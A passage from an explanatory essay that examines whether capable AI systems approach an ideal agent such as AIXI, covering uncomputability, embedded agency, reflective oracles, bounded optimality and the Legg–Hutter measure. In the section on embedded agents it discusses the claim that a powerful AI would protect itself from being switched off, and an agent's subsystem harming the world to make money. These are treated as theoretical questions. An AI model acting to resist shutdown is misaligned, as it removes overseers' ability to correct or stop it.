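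The agent's predictions of what it will go on to observe converge. If the agents with *w* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.4 have the same record of a million steps of habit, they will agree that the next step of habit gives a reward of 0.5, but they will still disagree about whether to depart. The disagreement ends if the record also contains someone else's departure in the same world. Leike explains that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it receives the history of some other policy that explored enough. It also learns on its own in certain worlds with a finite number of states and no way to get permanently stuck, if its hypotheses are confined to such worlds and it looks further and further ahead.

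So the repair works for decisions that resemble many recorded ones or that can be reversed. A model trained on an enormous record of human activity has seen the results of many actions it never took, which is an advantage over an AIXI that starts from nothing. But the record doesn't include what happens when an AI system does something irreversible that nobody has tried. People worried about powerful AI most want to forecast those decisions, and the prior still matters for them.

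### Expected utility and its many maximizers

Expected utility theory does not define a single ideal agent. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but not the content of those preferences, so a perfect maximizer of paperclips and a perfect maximizer of diamonds satisfy them equally well. AIXI replaces the utility function with a reward signal, but someone must still decide what produces the reward.

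Beliefs and goals are not even fully separable. As one participant in the online discussion pointed out, an agent that multiplies probabilities by utilities makes the same choices if a world's probability is raised and the utilities in that world are lowered to match. For example, an agent that gives the trap a weight of 0.4 but cares 2.25 times as much about what happens in the world with the trap will behave exactly like the agent with *w* = 0.6. Savage's theorem yields a unique set of probabilities only because it assumes that a prize is worth the same in every world.

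### What "approaching the ideal" can still mean

We can still say that a system approaches an ideal agent if we specify that agent's prior, goals and degree of patience. The system gets closer by doing better as judged by that prior and those goals. Two systems can each approach their own ideal agent without becoming more alike.

The first premise of the forecast therefore holds in a weaker form, with a family of ideals instead of a single one. A theorem applies to future systems only if it holds for the whole family or for the part of it that those systems approach. Coherence meets this condition, since every member is coherent by definition, but the conclusion that a machine built to win at chess would take apart human infrastructure does not. An AIXI rewarded for winning at chess, with a dogmatic prior in favor of ordinary play, would leave the power grid alone as long as it expected to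 win occasionally.

Leike and Hutter's theorem is only about what some priors do, and a defender of the theory can answer that no real system will have such a prior. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the expectations that training gives to neural networks, and it doesn't follow from the definition of AIXI.

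## Can an ideal agent be computed, or be part of the world it acts on?

Choosing a universal computer, a source of reward and a degree of patience picks out a single AIXI, but no program can calculate what it would do. That alone doesn't refute the limit reply, because no computer can print all the digits of π either, but a computer can get as close to π as anyone likes. The more important questions are whether programs can get close to AIXI in the same way, and whether AIXI is a sensible target for an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

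### Why no program can be AIXI

The probability of a string of observations under the universal prior is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it. One can approximate this sum by running all the programs in parallel, giving each a little time in turn, and adding a program's weight to the total when it prints the string. The total never falls, but nobody can tell how far it is below the true probability, since a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the string on the next one.

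Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that no program can compute the predictions. Suppose one could. Then a second program could run it and print 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a chance above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor gives each printed bit a chance of at most one half, so it gives the first *t* bits together a chance of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But the second program is also one of the predictor's hypotheses. If it is 200 bits long, it starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and because it gets every bit right, the predictor must always give the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰⁰. After 201 bits, that probability would also have to be at most 2⁻²⁰¹, which is a contradiction, so the predicting program cannot exist.

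A similar argument shows that AIXI as a whole is not computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a game that contains a copy of AIXI. The game gives reward 0 as long as the player does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after the first departure. If AIXI were computable, the game would be too, so it would have some starting weight *w* above zero. While AIXI plays, it receives no reward, and the reward it expects eventually falls below *w*. But departing is worth at least *w*, because the game gives the full reward for it and still has at least that much weight. AIXI would therefore have to depart from what AIXI does, which is impossible. The argument holds for every universal computer.

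### How far from computable?

Some uncomputable functions are easier to approximate than others. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually get as close to the right one as we like, though it never signals when it is that close. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal agent must be at least limit computable, since otherwise it can't guide practical research.

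AIXI with an endless future, as Hutter first defined it, fails this test for two reasons. First, when the estimated values of two actions keep getting closer, no amount of calculation shows whether they are exactly equal, and AIXI's rule for breaking ties depends on whether they are. Second, the original definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while the other gives 0.01 and leaves the world running with no further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second button.

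Leike and Hutter fix both faults by counting rewards received before the world ends and settling for a near-optimal agent, whose expected reward is always within a margin ε of the best possible. This agent is limit computable, and ε can shrink toward zero over time. This result is the best support for the limit reply, because it gives "approaching AIXI" an exact meaning.

However, the near-optimal agent need not be computable. Leike and Hutter describe another game, in which the player first sees a signal that picks out some program. The left button pays 0.5 forever. The right button pays 1 forever if the program eventually halts, and if it doesn't, the game ends. With a universal computer that gives this game enough weight, any agent within 1/9 of the best value must press right exactly when the program halts. Such an agent would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936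 that no program can. The difficulty comes from keeping every program as a hypothesis, not from planning. Leike proves that if the agent knows which computable environment it is in, and that environment is sure to continue, then a near-optimal policy is computable, though it might take an enormous amount of computation.

The comparison with π therefore holds only in part. A program can print a million digits of π that are guaranteed to be correct. But no general rule can give the computing time a program needs to come within ε of AIXI, because we could then run the program for that long and so compute a near-optimal agent. The approximation also need not improve steadily. Each prediction is a ratio of two estimates that both rise, so it can move away from the right value before it settles. The theorem shows that a program with unlimited computing time eventually comes within ε of AIXI, but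 it gives no reason to think that a system with ten times the computing power of another is closer.

### Programs built to resemble AIXI

Hutter also defined a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl accepts only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate. In each cycle it runs all the accepted programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well as any program within these limits that has such a proof. This takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps per cycle. For programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹, which is far too many steps to run.

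*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues, describes a working program that approximates AIXI. The program samples possible futures at random rather than working through all of them, and spends more samples on the moves that have done well so far. It also replaces AIXI's weighing of all computable worlds with context tree weighting, which mixes many rules that each predict the next bit from a limited number of the bits just before it, favoring the simpler rules. The same program learned to play tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man from experience alone.

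*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same work, claims that the method largely preserves AIXI's generality. This is true of the range of tasks the program can be connected to, but hardly true of what it can learn. For example, if a game shows a password on the first screen and asks for it a million screens later, the pattern is trivial for AIXI, but this program would miss it because it consults only a limited stretch of recent history. The work showed that AIXI could inspire a working program, which was an open question at the time, but it did not start a line of ever closer approximations that led to today's systems.

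### An agent outside its world

All of these programs run on computers, and computers are part of the world. AIXI's formula does not allow for this. Each of its hypotheses is a computable world, and AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis contains AIXI. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same material as the rest of it, and can break.

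The usual illustration is an anvil hanging over AIXI's computer. AIXI's formula has a "max" for every future cycle, so AIXI plans as if it will go on choosing the best action forever. It can't represent the possibility that the anvil would end its choosing. It can represent a world in which all rewards stop permanently once the anvil falls, which would be reason enough to leave the anvil alone. But AIXI has to come to expect that outcome without dropping the anvil, and it can't do so by reasoning that the computer under the anvil is the one that runs AIXI.

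Hutter has replied that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly managed not to destroy themselves. But people also feel pain, and those born without that sense often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give AIXI something similar by lowering its reward whenever its hardware is at risk. They could also tamper harmlessly with the hardware while it learns. The standard extension of AIXI to such cases treats the altered moves as if someone else had briefly chosen them, so the fact that they were altered teaches it nothing about the world. One variant instead works out what moves it would have made and compares them with the moves it observes. It can learn that interfering with a certain circuit board changes what happens, and infer that an anvil would interfere with the board permanently. This seems a good answer to the anvil problem, at least for an AIXI that people look after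 while it is learning. But the variant still never represents the computer as itself, and nobody has shown how a limited approximation of it would view an increase in its own computing power.

Researchers at MIRI have described a harder problem for AIXItl, which at least could exist in principle. One of the two ways to install it in a robot is to connect its output to the robot's motors. The robot then can't change its own program, even though doing so would sometimes benefit it. In one of their games, the robot can trade cargo worth $1 for cargo worth $100, but its partner agrees only if it can see a short program in the robot's memory that will carry out the trade. AIXItl can choose any movement, but it can't put that program in the robot's memory.

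In another of their games, the robot can either cooperate or, after a long calculation, exploit its partner. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If the robot exploits a cooperative partner, it gets 3 and the partner gets nothing. If the partner defects, each gets 1. The partner can measure the robot's temperature, and defects when it rises. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every move, so a robot running it is always hot and gets 1 point, while a simple robot that cooperates without much computation gets 2.

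The other way is to connect AIXItl's output to the memory that holds its program. From the second step on, the robot runs whatever AIXItl wrote there, which need not be AIXItl, so Hutter's theorems no longer apply. A robot that starts with no knowledge of its own workings would probably wreck itself. Defenders have answered that the wiring is at fault, and that humans can't rewrite their brains or stop them giving off heat either. This is a fair defense of AIXItl as a very intelligent machine, but an ideal agent is supposed to be the best possible one, and a much simpler program does better here.

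### What a theory of embedded agents would have to explain

*Embedded Agency* sorts the difficulties into four overlapping areas. One of them, decision theory, concerns what it means for an agent like Emmy to choose. AIXI can compare what each of its possible actions would lead to. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove which action it will take, and it is then unclear what "if I did the other thing" refers to.

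Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and decides by searching for proofs about what it would get from each choice. It finds a proof that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is correct because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, so an agent of this design is certain to make this mistake if it has enough computing power to find the proof.

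Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do can fail to solve this problem. If it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will associate turning right with being broken, and will keep turning left for that bad reason. Making the agent occasionally try each action helps, provided it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them.

Embedded world-models, another of the areas, concerns an agent too small to hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about its world. Its hypotheses then don't include the true one, so the theorem that a Bayesian reasoner's predictions come to match the truth no longer applies.

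Robust delegation is the problem of trusting a successor, and of improving oneself without losing one's goals. Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too, because it stands in the way of consistently trusting a reasoner more powerful than oneself. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might set up a part that only makes money, and that part might propose plans that make money by ruining the world. AIXI never needs a successor and has no parts, so its formula offers no guidance on either problem.

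### Letting the agent predict itself

The most developed repair uses a reflective oracle, which *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines as a device that takes a program, an input and a number *p*, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*. The program may itself query the oracle. It could therefore query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are false. But the oracle has to be correct only when the probability is above or below *p*, and may answer at random when it is exactly *p*. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the definition allows the random answer.

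Agents that share such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. This matters in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to calculate the other's move, each calculation depends on the other and neither finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that players with a reflective oracle learn to predict each other if they know the rules. If they care mainly about the present round, they eventually show heads and tails about equally often, which is the only stable way to play.

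Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure guesses rough answers to the first *k* questions, checks the guesses by running the programs for *k* steps, and extends the answers that pass to more questions and finer precision. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a version of AIXI with such an oracle, which can be part of its own world, is limit computable without any margin ε. Nobody has shown this for the original AIXI.

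The repair assumes that all the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical, and it is hard to reconcile with human players. There are also many reflective oracles, which differ in how they fill in the answers the definition leaves open, and nothing so far singles out one of them. Specifying a particular ideal agent therefore requires choosing an oracle as well as a universal computer.

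Wyeth and Hutter also examined a more direct repair, which people had usually assumed would fail, though nobody had proved it. Their "joint AIXI" keeps the universal prior but applies it to one long sequence of its own actions and the world's responses, so that it predicts both. They considered a very simple world that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next response will be a copy. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities always add up to 1 lets it learn this world and every other deterministic one. Even without rescaling, joint AIXI may avoid the failure, because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, whereas joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce such a sequence.

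Meulemans and colleagues take self-prediction further. Their agents weigh hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they use a reflective oracle to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. Shorter programs still get more weight. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore favors universes whose agents resemble each other, and the agent treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do.

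This changes what the ideal agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its opponent's move as independent of its own defects, even against an exact copy of itself. An agent of the new kind expects the copy to make the same move it does, so it can rationally cooperate. Philosophers have argued for decades about which agent is right. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents might set a gold standard for embedded agents that deal with one another, but those who think the copy's move should count as independent will reject that standard. Their convergence theorem also shows only that each agent's behavior becomes nearly the best by its own beliefs.

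### Is any of these the limit of physical systems?

For many tasks the original AIXI remains a reasonable ideal. The weather doesn't depend on which computer is forecasting it, so a forecasting system loses nothing by treating itself as an outside observer. But when the agent's own hardware affects the result, getting closer to AIXI can make an agent worse. In the game with the temperature sensor, a closer approximation runs more programs and gives off more heat. However much computing power a system gains, its computer is still in the world, so it gets no closer to Alexei's position outside the game, and in this respect AIXI is not the limit of physical systems.

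This affects a well-known conclusion people draw from ideal agents, that a powerful AI would protect itself from being switched off. AIXI can't represent being switched off, only its rewards stopping. People who expect an AI to protect its hardware are picturing something like Emmy, which knows that it runs on a machine and what would happen if the machine stopped. Future AI may well be more like Emmy, but then the expectation needs support from a theory of embedded agents or from Arbital's informal argument about off-switches, because AIXI's optimality theorems don't support it.

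The version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is a better candidate for the limit, since it can include itself among its hypotheses and a program can approach it. But this agent still has unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation, and they don't know how it would treat the chance to improve itself. A physical agent has to decide how long to think, whether to acquire more hardware and whether to trust a smarter successor. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no reason to do any of this. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the other extreme with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Between these extremes, one could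 keep the agent's limits and look for the best program that a given machine can run.

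## Is the true limit an agent that makes the best use of limited computation?

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argued that AI research had chosen the wrong ideal, because no machine can be perfectly rational in a world that changes while it computes. They proposed aiming instead for the program that does best on a given machine. A defender of the limit reply can adopt this ideal and hold that AI systems approach the best programs for their hardware. Unlike AIXI, such programs can run on real computers, but they need not behave like AIXI or any other expected utility maximizer.

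### Judging programs instead of actions

Shannon's perfect chess program would lose on time under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, because it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started.

Their own standard applies to an agent program, which takes in observations, updates its memory and outputs actions. The action may be to do nothing while the program is still calculating. The machine, *M*, determines how much the program can store and how many instructions it can carry out from one moment to the next. The environment class, *E*, is the set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each. The designer also chooses a utility function to score what happens, and the program need not contain it. If *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the expected score of program *l* on machine *M*, the bounded-optimal program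 is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where *L*ₘ (written with a capital *M* in the formula) is the set of programs that the machine can run.

Such a program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so it could hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of these programs must have the best expected result in a chess tournament, though nobody knows which. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who considers bounded optimality the right goal, warns that finding a provably optimal program is usually intractable, and that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face.

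### A mail sorter with deadlines

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and when the next one comes, the machine has to act on its best answer so far or the letters will jam.

Suppose the sorter has three procedures for reading a zip code. One takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time, another takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and the third takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it alone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although it is less accurate. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one also scores 0.25, and no sequence does better.

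On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure takes 3.5 seconds and scores 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while the 5-second one scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The most accurate procedure is now the best choice, so doubling the speed has changed which program is optimal.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a letter sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, with slower networks being more accurate. At the most productive rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, and irregular arrivals hardly affected it. They concluded that a bounded agent would do well to have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication". This sounds more like the collection of habits that critics see in a neural network than like AIXI.

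### Table, search and expected utility

The best program can also change in kind as the machine improves. Imagine a chess program that forfeits the game if it takes more than a second to move. There are three candidates, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Program | Steps per move | Games won if it finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the pattern on the board in a stored table of moves | 2,000 | 30% |
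| Try each of 30 moves and 30 replies, and count the pieces left | 900,000 | 60% |
| Estimate the probability of every reply and the chance of winning after each | 10 billion | 90% |

On a machine that runs 10,000 steps per second, the table is the best program because only it finishes in time. At a million steps per second, the search is best. Neither calculates an expected utility. The table doesn't represent winning, and the search assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. Only a machine that runs 10 billion steps per second should use the third program.

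The table is not a rough version of the third program. Cut off after 10,000 steps, that program would barely have begun to consider its first move, and it would play much worse than the table. Russell and Subramanian believed, without proof, that programs designed to reach the right answer eventually may be poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal ones. By contrast, Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, defends starting from the ideal in cognitive science, where researchers derive an optimal model and then use its mismatches with human behavior to identify limits such as memory. That method requires observed behavior to compare with the model, which nobody has for a future AI.

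### Thinking about how much to think

An agent could instead decide for itself how long to think. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximizes expected utility while accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. A type II chess player would choose which lines to examine so as to find the best move it can before its time runs out.

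But working out which lines are worth examining is often harder than choosing a move. It also takes time, so the player should first work out how much of that planning to do, which takes time too, and so on without end. For example, if the mail sorter spent 3 seconds deciding which procedure to run and then chose the 5-second one, it would finish in 8 seconds and score 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, instead of 0.25.

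Bounded optimality escapes the regress because it compares whole programs by their results, and the agent doesn't have to make the comparison. A program may still reason about its own reasoning, which researchers call metareasoning, if the benefit outweighs the time it takes. For example, many chess programs use a simple rule to decide how far to look ahead. *Bounded optimality*, a list of Eric Horvitz's papers on the subject, includes a 1990 report with J. S. Breese on the ideal division of time between metareasoning and solving the problem. The designer still has to find the best program, which may take a great deal of work, but doesn't have to do so within the program's time limits.

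### Allowing for a faster machine

Because a small change in speed can change the best program, strict bounded optimality makes it hard to prove anything general. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant *k* such that, for every rival program *l*′,

$$V(l, kM, E) \ge V(l', M, E)$$

where *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast as *M*. In other words, the program needs only a constant speed-up to match the best that any program can do on the original machine. A second version compares worst cases as environments become more complex. For ordinary problems, such as sorting a list, it reduces to the usual way of judging algorithms, which ignores constant factors.

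This standard allows one program to serve many deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and gives its best answer when the actual deadline arrives. Running the procedures one after another wastes some time, but a machine four times as fast makes up for it. With the sorter's three procedures, after half a second the faster machine has an answer that is right 20% of the time, and after 2.75 seconds it has one that is right 70% of the time. The original machine, running the 2-second and 5-second procedures in turn, needs 2 seconds to reach 20% and 7 seconds to reach 50%.

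The usefulness of the standard depends largely on the size of *k*. On the slowest chess machine, the search meets the standard with a *k* of 90. The expected utility calculation also meets it, but only with a *k* of a million, which is of no use to the owner of the slow machine. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with a program that meets the standard unless *k* were enormous. They speculate that good designs will stay the same over a wide range of speeds, provided that the machine is neither so small that every upgrade changes the best program nor so powerful that it can calculate perfect decisions. If they are right, a single ideal might guide several generations of hardware, but it would be a design for machines in that range, not the unlimited agent.

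### Reasoning without knowing every consequence

An expected utility maximizer must also know every logical consequence of what it believes. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. According to standard theory, one should calculate the digit and take the bet if it is 1. Nobody can do that, and it seems reasonable to treat the bet as a coin toss worth 0.5 and take the 0.6. But the definition of π settles the digit, so the laws of probability require the probability that it is 1 to be either 0 or 1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes more generally that probabilities calculated with limited resources can't be expected to obey those laws.

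In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for such probabilities called logical induction. They treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices change as a slow but reliable process proves more theorems. A reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that a computer can run quickly can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the reasoner forever charged $0.70 for tickets on statements that particular remote digits of π are even. A trader could profit without end by selling those tickets, so the prices must settle at $0.50 unless some fast method can predict the digits.

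Logical induction offers a sensible definition of "rational" that a computer can meet. However, as *ARCHES* notes, it sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. We would need both to forecast how close a future system will come to the unlimited ideal.

Prices alone don't tell an agent what to do, so Oesterheld and colleagues define a standard for an agent that faces a long series of choices. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and predicts the reward. In the long run, the agent's own predictions must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent does, the agent may dismiss it only after repeatedly following its recommendations and getting less reward than the hypothesis predicted. One algorithm that meets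 the standard holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its predicted reward, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but small regular allowances give them further chances.

Now suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet whose reward is a binary digit of π, and that the digit's position doubles each round. If no fast method predicts the digits, the agent learns to take the 0.6. An agent with unlimited computation would take the bet whenever the digit was 1 and the 0.6 otherwise, earning about 0.8 on average. Nobody knows whether a computer can guess the *n*th digit better than chance without doing work roughly proportional to *n*. If it can't, a machine a thousand times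 as fast would predict the digits for only about ten more rounds before falling back to 0.6, so more speed would only delay the average loss of 0.2 per round.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer "cannot exist". Their own standard constrains an agent only in the long run. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that judges all the hypotheses computable within some time limit can't run within that limit. Two such agents playing each other can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. So the standard rules out some foolish behavior but doesn't determine what a rational agent will do.

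### A world that stays larger than the agent

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), and his former student Khurram Javed have a broader reason to expect a lasting gap. Their 2024 big world hypothesis, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Sutton calls this obvious in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, because the world contains many other agents. No agent can therefore be optimal. The best it can do is use an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in, and keep learning as it moves to other parts.

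*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, to a small agent, such a world seems to be always changing. A thermostat that can store only one number as its forecast of tomorrow's temperature has to keep revising that number as the seasons pass. With room for 365 numbers, it could store the whole yearly cycle and stop revising, until a pattern longer than a year made its forecasts wrong. Russell and Subramanian similarly wrote in 1995 that if a learning agent's program is too small, there may be no stable best configuration, and the agent will have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

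Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the agent as part of its environment. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell turns on or off depending on its eight neighbors. The grid can run any program, so a finite patch of it can be an agent. However large the patch is, it has a limited number of possible internal states, so there are some patterns of behavior it cannot produce.

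They then give the agent the goal of maximizing its interactivity, which is high when its future behavior is complex on its own but much simpler to describe given its past. They prove that when an agent pursues a practical version of this goal, its capacity always limits its score, and it does worse if it stops learning. The capacity limit follows from the agent being part of the world. The need to keep learning comes more from the choice of goal, because the score measures the benefit of continued learning and is zero for an agent that has stopped. An agent rewarded for playing tic-tac-toe could learn the game perfectly and then stop learning. In a test where the agents saw only their own actions, standard deep networks failed to sustain their interactivity, while simplified (linear) ones succeeded and improved markedly with more layers.

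*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines a bounded agent without reference to its goal. The agent has a finite set of internal states and a fixed filter that lets through only some of the signals in its environment. An agent with a thousand states must sort all its possible pasts into a thousand groups and respond the same way to any two pasts in a group that end in the same observation. AIXI can respond differently to every past. Adding states makes the groups finer, but there are always more possible pasts than groups.

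### Does the gap close?

More computation should bring the best program closer to the perfect agent, because a larger machine can run every program that a smaller one can, so its best score is at least as high. This assumes that the machine can leave its extra capacity idle. The economists Monte and Said showed that extra memory can be worthless to an agent, and even harmful if the agent can't ignore it. If a task lasts a limited time, some machine is large enough to play it perfectly. But with 100 rounds and 10 possible observations in each, a perfect policy is a table with about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The convergence therefore holds mathematically but is irrelevant to anything people could build. Even a machine that did store the table would only act as if it maximized expected utility.

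The size of the machine relative to its problem is what matters in practice. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, studied how best to learn with limited memory. If the number of possible states of the world is much smaller than the memory, the best learner is almost Bayesian, meaning that it updates its beliefs nearly as probability theory requires. As the world grows, the best learner departs further from Bayesian updating. In a big world it may use rules of thumb, treat related pieces of evidence as independent, or stay overconfident forever, and Leung found that some of these habits are never optimal in a small world. So such mistakes in an AI system would not show that it was badly designed.

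Whether the gap closes therefore depends on whether problems grow along with machines. Tic-tac-toe doesn't grow, and a fast enough mail sorter can run its most accurate procedure on every letter. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that larger networks converge toward the same simple account of the data. If that is right, even a system trained on the whole world might capture the process that generates it, and the part of the world that matters would be small enough to learn. Science offers some support for this, since short laws explain many observations. But an agent can know the laws of physics without knowing what a rival will do next. In markets, negotiations and wars, the problem consists of other agents with similar resources, so upgrading every agent also makes each agent's problem larger.

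Limits can also reverse a conclusion about ideal agents. When two players without limits play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's memory is small enough compared with the length of the game. Starting from the ideal agent and adding a few random mistakes would give the wrong forecast here.

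Capability can grow in two ways, with different consequences for the limit reply. Better programs for the same hardware bring a system closer to the best program its machine can run, which may be a table or a set of habits. Better hardware changes which program is best, and brings that program closer to the unlimited agent only if the problem doesn't grow as fast as the hardware. The evidence supports the defenders for tasks of fixed size and the critics for contests among equals, though an AI much larger than everyone around it might face a fairly small world. Limited memory also gives the defenders an argument. A table covering every situation soon becomes too big to store, so the best program for a wide class of environments has to use more general procedures, and predicting the consequences of actions may be one of them.

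## Is it circular to define intelligence as closeness to an ideal agent?

The limit reply holds that systems approach an ideal as they become more capable, so its defenders need a way to tell which of two systems is more capable. One well-known measure comes from the theory of AIXI. If we adopt that measure, the reply is true only because of how we have defined "capable".

### The Legg–Hutter measure

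Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula. The score of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

*E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is π's expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The weights are those of the universal prior, but here they determine an agent's score instead of its predictions.

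Some weighting is necessary, because infinitely many environments can't have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments partly because ordinary intelligence tests already favor simple patterns. A test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 counts 10 as the right answer, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

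The resulting rankings look sensible. Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one environment of small weight and fails in nearly all the others. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, since most environments have some regularity the table can exploit. A learner that also looks two steps ahead does better still. For example, an agent on a playground slide might get a small reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing, and 16 times the resting reward for sliding down. The basic learner mostly rests at the bottom, while the one that looks ahead climbs.

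AIXI scores highest by construction because it maximizes expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is no coincidence, since they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

### Where the circle lies

Suppose we measure a system's capability by its Legg–Hutter score, and its closeness to the ideal by how near that score is to AIXI's, which is the highest possible. Then "more capable systems are closer to the ideal" means only that systems with higher scores are nearer the highest score. This is true of thermostats and chess programs, and it would be true whatever neural networks turned out to be like. The forecast that AI systems' scores will keep rising could fail, but it concerns how well future systems will perform. Defenders use the limit reply to support claims about how those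 systems will choose, such as that they will have consistent preferences or protect themselves from being switched off.

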